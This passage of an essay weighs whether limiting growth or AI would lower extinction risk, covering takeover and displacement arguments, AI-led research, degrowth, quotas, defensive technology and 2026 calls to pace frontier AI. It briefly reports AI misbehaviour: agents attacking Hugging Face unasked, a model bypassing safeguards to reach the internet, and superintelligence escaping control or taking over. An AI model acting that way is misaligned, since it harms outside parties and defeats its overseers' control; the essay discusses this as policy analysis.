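| The AI stops working | People can't run what it leaves behind | Afterwards, if they can't recover |

Only the fourth failure comes from growth itself. The side effects might be weapons that somebody eventually uses, poisons that build up in air and water, or a loss of purpose and social ties. The danger depends heavily on how fast the risk rises with consumption. If the risk starts at 0.01% a year and rises in proportion to consumption, the chance that everyone has died passes one half after about 277 years at 1.75% growth, or about 29 years at 30% growth. Growiec and Prettner prefer a gentler formula, in which the risk rises with the logarithm of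 consumption, but no data exist to choose between the two. With the same starting risk, and consumption starting at 50 times the survival minimum, their formula gives about 440 years at 30% growth.

It is also unclear why the AI would let the risk increase. Growiec and Prettner say that its values might have become fixed before anyone realised that growth was dangerous. But an AI that valued human survival would only need to learn a new fact, such as that a certain pollutant is deadly, not change its values. The failure is easier to believe if the AI's goal never properly included human survival, but then the problem is that the goal is too narrow.

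Growiec and Prettner combine these failures to calculate the chance of "doom", which for them includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Their formula is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If each is one half, the total is 19%. Even if the goals were certain to be right at the start, the total would still be 12.5%. They describe these inputs as illustrations, and different inputs can give almost any answer.

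### Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known recent argument that AI will kill everyone doesn't depend on economic growth. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that companies train modern AI systems on vast amounts of data until they behave as wanted, rather than programming their goals directly. Good behaviour in training doesn't show what a system would pursue if it became far more capable, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would almost certainly pursue something that people would not have chosen. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need, and could defeat any attempt to stop it. Engineers couldn't learn from the first failure, because nobody would survive it.

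This is the first failure on Growiec and Prettner's list. It could happen even in a stagnant economy if one laboratory had enough chips. Growth contributes only by funding the laboratory. In Pueyo's scenario, every AI does what its firm wants, and people still lose because of what firms compete to do. Solving Yudkowsky and Soares's problem would therefore not solve Pueyo's. Kulveit and his colleagues make the same point about their own scenario, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

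Settling the two arguments would also take different evidence. To test the displacement argument, one would look at wages, ownership and the independence of governments. To test Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, one would study what trained systems do when they have the chance to escape control, and how suddenly their abilities could grow.

### How much AI research AI does

AI's abilities could grow very suddenly if AI took over the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

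AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks that need people would therefore speed up research more than automating all the others.

An independent test found that some of these tasks are still hard for machines. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and newer models have appeared since.

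For the process to keep accelerating, each improvement must also bring the next one sooner. Suppose AI did all the research. Progress would keep speeding up if doubling the research effort more than doubled AI's ability to do research, but if it less than doubled that ability, progress would slow down again as the easy discoveries ran out. A company can't tell which is true from the share of its work that AI does, because that share can rise to 100% in either case.

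### People who would welcome successors

Some people think the end of humanity would be acceptable if something better replaced it. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that people should plan for succession by AI instead of fearing it. The founders of e/acc say they have no special loyalty to biological life. They don't generally want anyone killed, but they think intelligence or civilisation is what matters and that insisting on human bodies is a prejudice.

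One can accept much of the case for AI succeeding humans and still reject the economy that Pueyo describes. Parents are usually glad if their children outlive and surpass them, but they would take no comfort in a factory that outlived their children. If the machines had no experiences, nobody would benefit from an economy of firms selling equipment to one another. Bostrom called such a future a "Disneyland with no children". Competition would select firms for their growth, whether or not their machines had experiences, so even people who welcome succession have reason to fear it happening through the market.

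The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, rejects the ideal of superior "posthumans" spreading through space. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023), Torres argues that Silicon Valley's leaders share this dream, and that it takes almost no account of what people outside a narrow Western elite might want. Pursuing it already does harm, for example to the Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour sorting violent and sexual material for OpenAI. Torres thinks that most of humanity would lose out if the dream came true, and that many groups of people might even be eliminated. This is a strong criticism of anyone who would risk living people for the sake of imagined ones, but Torres acknowledges that it doesn't apply to people who fear AI simply because they don't want to die.

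### Sceptics

Torres, however, doubts the danger itself, arguing that nobody has explained how an AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky has suggested engineered germs and tiny machines that multiply in the atmosphere. His defenders might answer that a superintelligence would find methods beyond human understanding, but Torres replies that anything could then happen, including human survival. Torres also rejects the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention, since one could say the same of a warning that the next sneeze will blow up the universe.

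This is a fair complaint about particular stories, but a warning doesn't need that much detail. An amateur playing the world chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the champion will make. The comparison is limited, because chess has fixed rules and the champion has a record of winning, while no superintelligence exists. The objection is also weak against displacement, which works through prices, wages and laws rather than a secret weapon, so people can examine every step.

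Others suspect that talk of extinction serves the industry. In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Prospect responded that such claims flatter the companies, since those who praise AI and those who dread it both proclaim how powerful it is. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the same article that journalists treat the people building AI as the experts and ignore their critics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, says that rules written for "a future fantasy" distract from governing the technology that already exists.

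A company might well profit from seeming to have a terrifying machine, but profit is a poor explanation for the warnings from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to shut the work down, and from Coxon, who gave up his job. Even a self-serving warning can be true, so one has to examine the reasons for it. Any researcher's guess of 10% is a weak reason by itself.

The charge of distraction depends on the danger in question. A government preparing for a sudden takeover by a superintelligence might neglect workers losing their jobs today. But lost jobs and the unaccountable power of AI companies, which Prospect lists among the real and present harms, are also the first stages of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and his colleagues propose taxing AI's profits and requiring human oversight of important decisions, and a sceptic could support both without believing that humans will go extinct.

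## Would limiting technological growth make extinction less likely?

People who fear extinction disagree about what to limit. Daly wanted to limit the flow of energy and materials, Joy wanted scientists to give up certain kinds of research, and many people now want to limit only AI. A limit can prevent extinction only if it applies to whatever would cause it, so a cap on coal would not protect people from an engineered virus.

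### Daly's quotas

In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), Daly proposed that governments set a yearly quota for each basic resource and auction the right to extract it. Buyers could use the resource as they liked, so markets would still decide what to make. Nearly everything an economy extracts eventually becomes waste, so a limit on extraction would limit pollution too. Daly also wanted a minimum and a maximum income, because the poor could no longer gain from economic growth. To keep the population steady, he took up the economist Kenneth Boulding's idea of tradable licences to have children, about two per couple. He later preferred voluntary family planning, and births per woman worldwide have roughly halved since the early 1970s without such licences.

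The quotas would work well against exhaustion if governments enforced them. If human energy use stayed at 20 terawatts, waste heat would stay at about 0.04 watts per square metre. The overshoot in World3 would also be much less likely, because it depends on growth.

The quotas would do little to prevent dangerous inventions. Daly wanted technology to keep improving, and in his later lists of policies he proposed freeing knowledge from private ownership, since sharing it costs almost nothing. That would speed the spread of instructions for making both vaccines and pathogens.

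The quotas probably wouldn't constrain AI either. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion, or $10 billion a year if its owner writes it off over five years. At $80 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $0.7 billion a year. If quotas doubled the price of electricity, the total cost would rise by only about 7%, so AI companies could easily outbid an aluminium smelter for power.

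Stopping growth in output wouldn't stop the AI race either. From 2023 to 2025, world output grew by about 3% a year, while capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, much of it for AI, rose from about $150 billion a year to about $400 billion. The 2025 figure is only a third of 1% of world output, so this spending could rise tenfold without economic growth if investors spent less on other things. Some investors would lose interest if they no longer expected growth, but a firm that replaces its workers with AI saves their wages whether or not the economy grows. Governments can also build weapons without growth. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, after economic collapse and famine in the 1990s.

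### Degrowth and competition

Under degrowth, rich countries would cut their use of energy and materials, then hold it steady. The cut itself would matter little in the long run. Rich countries use about 40% of the world's energy, so if they halved their use, the world total would fall by a fifth. If the world total then grew by 2% a year, it would return to its previous level in 11 years.

Pueyo has a different reason for wanting degrowth. He doubts that rules alone can control many competing firms, so he wants to change what they compete for. Demand for a firm's products would rise with the wages it pays and fall with the resources it uses. He suggests doing this through the "common good balance sheet" of the Austrian writer Christian Felber, on which firms report their social and environmental performance so that customers and governments can favour the better ones. The sheet could include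 a score for how dangerous a firm's software is. Pueyo thinks that firms under less pressure to innovate would develop technology more slowly, and that fewer people would want to build dangerous AI.

This directly addresses the cause of displacement, but customers would have to apply enormous pressure. Suppose a firm has sales of 100, pays 60 in wages and 35 in other costs, and keeps 5. If machines could do the workers' jobs for 40, its profit would rise to 25. Assuming its costs shrink along with its sales, the firm would have to lose more than 80% of its customers before replacing all its workers became less profitable than keeping them. A tax of more than 20 on the machines would also deter it, but Pueyo considers ordinary regulation of this kind insufficient.

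A smaller economy doesn't necessarily have weaker competition. When total sales are flat, a firm can grow only by taking customers from others, and cutting its wage bill is one way to do that. So in Pueyo's plan, AI would slow down mainly because of the new incentives rather than lower output.

Pueyo also argued in 2018 that the reforms must come before a possible point of no return, which could arrive well before superintelligence. No large economy has adopted anything like his plan, and AI companies now release new models every few months.

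### Giving up a field

Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment. President Nixon gave up America's in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. Joy wanted something similar for the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with inspections and an oath by scientists not to do it. He knew that this work would be harder to inspect than biological weapons, because companies do much of it in private.

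The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is an imperfect precedent for giving up a technology. It provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Giving up a technology works better when nobody has much to gain from cheating. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life and might therefore escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards such organisms and stopped. The first mirror cell was probably at least ten years away, so no army or company yet depended on one.

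How much people give up also matters. They would lose almost nothing by giving up mirror bacteria, compared with abandoning all genetic engineering. If they had done the latter in 2000, they would not have had the best COVID-19 vaccines. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines, many of them products of genetic engineering, prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year.

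### Protection first

In 2002 Bostrom suggested trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this policy differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). The technologies to speed up include safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous (such as a filter on a coal plant's chimney), defensive technologies, which protect people from it (a sea wall), and substitutes, which bring similar benefits at less risk (a solar farm).

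The order in which technologies arrive affects the risk of extinction. Suppose an engineered disease becomes possible in 20 years, a complete defence arrives in 40, and the yearly risk of extinction in between is 0.1%. The total risk is about 2%. Doubling the speed of all technology halves the gap and cuts the risk to about 1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed. Delaying the disease by five years and bringing the defence forward by 15 closes the gap and removes the risk.

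Funders would have to know which technologies reduce the risk and which add to it, and they can get this wrong. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed how to train AI using people's judgements of its behaviour. Five years later the same method helped to produce ChatGPT, which greatly intensified the AI race. In Faster, please!, Pethokoukis cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people can't do anything if they must first know how everything will turn out. Pethokoukis would rather rely on wealth and general know-how to deal with problems as they arise. This is sensible for most inventions, whose effects nobody can foresee, but some cases are easy, such as air filters, which can't start an epidemic.

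Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a movement for more progress in technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics, secure software and local energy supplies. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called it d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defensive but also for decentralised and democratic.

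These defences don't require anyone to find the attacker first. If each infected person passes a disease to three others, measures that block 70% of transmission reduce that to 0.9, and the epidemic dies out. Stopping a disease as contagious as measles, which each infected person passes to about 15 others, would require blocking more than 93%, so clean air might not be enough by itself. Clean air would also reduce colds and influenza, which gives people a reason to pay for it now.

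Defence is much less promising against a superintelligence, which could look for ways around anything people built. Buterin suggested that people might keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers, which is close to the future Harvey and Rollo dread. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he added a fallback in case holding AI companies and users liable for harm wasn't enough. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. Each renewal would cover every chip or none, so nobody could switch off only a rival's. He imagined using this system to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The computing power behind the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so such a cut would set developers back by roughly one and a half to three years' growth.

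### What people asked for

Most recent campaigns would limit only AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement, which now has more than 100,000 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bloomington's city council passed a resolution against general AI on June 10, 2026. Rollo, a council member, says Bloomington was the first city to pass one. The council has no power over laboratories in California, so the resolution was an appeal to others to act.

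The next appeal came from employees of the leading AI companies, who launched a letter in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatories. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means for a slowdown, but not for an immediate slowdown. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

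In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside every leading company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

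Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for delaying AI near the dangerous point instead of long before it, but such a delay requires companies to recognise that point before they pass it.

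Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Pueyo had hoped that powerful people would support limits once they saw that AI threatened them too. They did, but only for AI, and none of them asked for degrowth.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much more. On September 23, they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules for it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years and efforts to extend the ban worldwide. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could cover AI much less capable than the kind Yudkowsky fears.

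### What companies and governments did

The American government refused to slow AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, President Trump told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that he had signed an order in June for companies to share new models with the government before release, but only voluntarily.

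Some companies did slow down a little. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On November 30 Anthropic said it had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve the abilities of later models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, and that it was moving more than 100 further employees to safety and related work.

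Neither company stopped releasing advanced models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, says that Anthropic has since put further general releases on hold, and that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It also reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

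These gaps limit what one company can achieve. Suppose Anthropic would develop a dangerous ability in 24 months and its closest rival in 27. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the ability arrives six weeks later. If it waits a year, the ability arrives only three months later, because the rival develops it first. Even if every American company stopped, Chinese companies might develop the ability within a year of the original date. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is at least eight times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, and no company can provide it alone.

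In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to meet safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

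The waiting period would matter most if AI research became very fast. A company that needed 30 days to develop each model could make 12 a year without a waiting period, eight with Anthropic's 14 days and three with 90 days. With 90 days, a company that needed 180 days per model would go from two a year to about 1.4. But three models a year could still be too many if each was far more capable than the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

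In the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project say that regulators don't know how to judge a model's dangers, so official approval could make reckless development look safe. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have weakened some state laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

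On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limit could rise as safety improved. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But as OpenAI's chief scientist concedes in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, companies calculate perplexity differently. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is.

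A joint slowdown might be illegal without a law allowing it, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can be guilty of forming a cartel. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the politics to change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

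### Stagnation and delayed cures

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argues against stopping technology in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay still. If technology had stopped in the 1920s, people would have had no good replacement for coal. If it stops after engineered diseases become easy to make but before good defences exist, people could be stuck with that danger for centuries.

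Stagnation could also happen without anyone choosing it. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that American research effort had to double about every 13 years to keep incomes growing at the same rate, because new ideas were getting harder to find. As populations shrink, the world may run short of researchers. AI could make up the shortage, so a permanent ban on AI might remove the best way out of a dangerous stage.

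This objection counts heavily against any permanent stop that includes protective research. It mostly doesn't apply to a policy of putting protection first or to Daly's quotas, which would still let technology improve. Delaying AI by a few years is also very different from centuries of stagnation. In 2025 MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and leave institutions too little time to respond.

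Even a short delay could lead to preventable deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Andreessen calls such delays murder. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths, or 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if future generations counted for nothing. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough.

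People with a fatal illness might reasonably choose differently, because they could lose their only chance of a cure. A permanent ban is also much harder to defend on these grounds, since the deaths would keep adding up. But medical research can continue under a limit on the most powerful AI, using the narrower systems that Rollo praises.

### Rivals and the power to enforce limits

A country that limits itself may lose power to one that doesn't. If one economy stops growing while another of the same size grows by 3% a year, the second will be more than four times as large after 50 years. This is a serious objection to a steady state or degrowth in one country. It largely doesn't apply to developing defensive technologies, because clean air and secure software make a country safer whatever its rivals do.

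An effective limit on AI would require an agreement that includes China. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Fear of authoritarian states would then be a much weaker reason to refuse. Such a pause would be easier to police than a ban on dangerous biology, because the largest models need huge numbers of advanced chips that only a few factories can make.

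This advantage may not last. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 550 in five years, even if the chips didn't improve. Enforcement that now involves watching a few hundred buildings might eventually involve watching ordinary offices and restricting what researchers publish. A permanent ban could gradually require something like Bostrom's global policing, with its danger of permanent tyranny.

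Even a modest law gives officials a lot of power. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, as reported by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the regulators, and that expensive rules would protect large companies from new competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, answers that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI in public. Public attention will help only while it lasts, so an expiry date for the law and independent courts would be better protection. Buterin's rule that either all chips run or none do would at least stop officials from favouring a particular company.

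### Whether halting AI halts technology

Many supporters of an AI pause say they welcome technology in general and make an exception only for AI. Their opponents reply that this exception will soon cover nearly all technology. If AI can replace human labour, it may raise growth tenfold and produce most new inventions. Pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, which was one technology but became the basis of many others.

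This is partly true, especially as a criticism of a permanent ban. But suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 20% a year. A pause would give up nine tenths of that growth and leave the 2% that rich countries have long had. People invented antibiotics, jet aircraft and the internet while growth was at that rate, so it would be strange to call this a halt to technology. Firms would also keep finding uses for existing AI. The comparison with electricity also leaves out the reason for the pause, since nobody in 1880 had good grounds to think that power stations might kill everyone.

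Some critics of growth hope that limiting AI would lead to other limits. In a passage reproduced in Great Transition Initiative's *Why Artificial Intelligence Must Be Stopped Now*, the writer Richard Heinberg suggests that banning AI might make people and governments recognise the need for limits in general. The 1987 treaty limiting CFCs is a discouraging precedent, because world emissions of carbon dioxide have since risen by more than half.

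### Which remedies survive

The objections affect the remedies very differently.

| Remedy | Dangers it could reduce | Objections that mostly fail | Objections that still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource quotas | Exhaustion | Stagnation, delayed cures | Rivals may keep growing, and AI and engineered diseases escape the quotas |
| Degrowth with new incentives for firms | Exhaustion, displacement | Stagnation, if protective research continues | Rivals may keep growing, and the reforms would probably come too late for AI |
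| Giving up a narrow field | Fatal inventions in that field | Stagnation, delayed cures | Others may cheat in secret |
| Protection first | Engineered disease, attacks on software | Stagnation, delayed cures, rivals, excessive power | People may choose the wrong technologies, and defence may fail against superintelligence |
| Temporary limit on the most powerful AI | Superintelligence, and displacement for a time | Stagnation, delayed cures, halting technology | Rivals, unless they join |
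| Permanent ban on such AI | Superintelligence, and much displacement | Delayed cures, if the risk from AI is large and lasting | Rivals, stagnation, halting technology and the growing power needed to enforce it |

Developing protective technology is the proposal that best withstands objections, and a country can start on it without anyone else's agreement. A temporary limit on AI would address the danger that this technology protects against least well, but it requires rivals to cooperate and the time to be used well. Two years of delay would achieve little if companies used them to stockpile chips, because they could then train much larger models as soon as the limit ended. An agreement would therefore have to cover chips as well as training.
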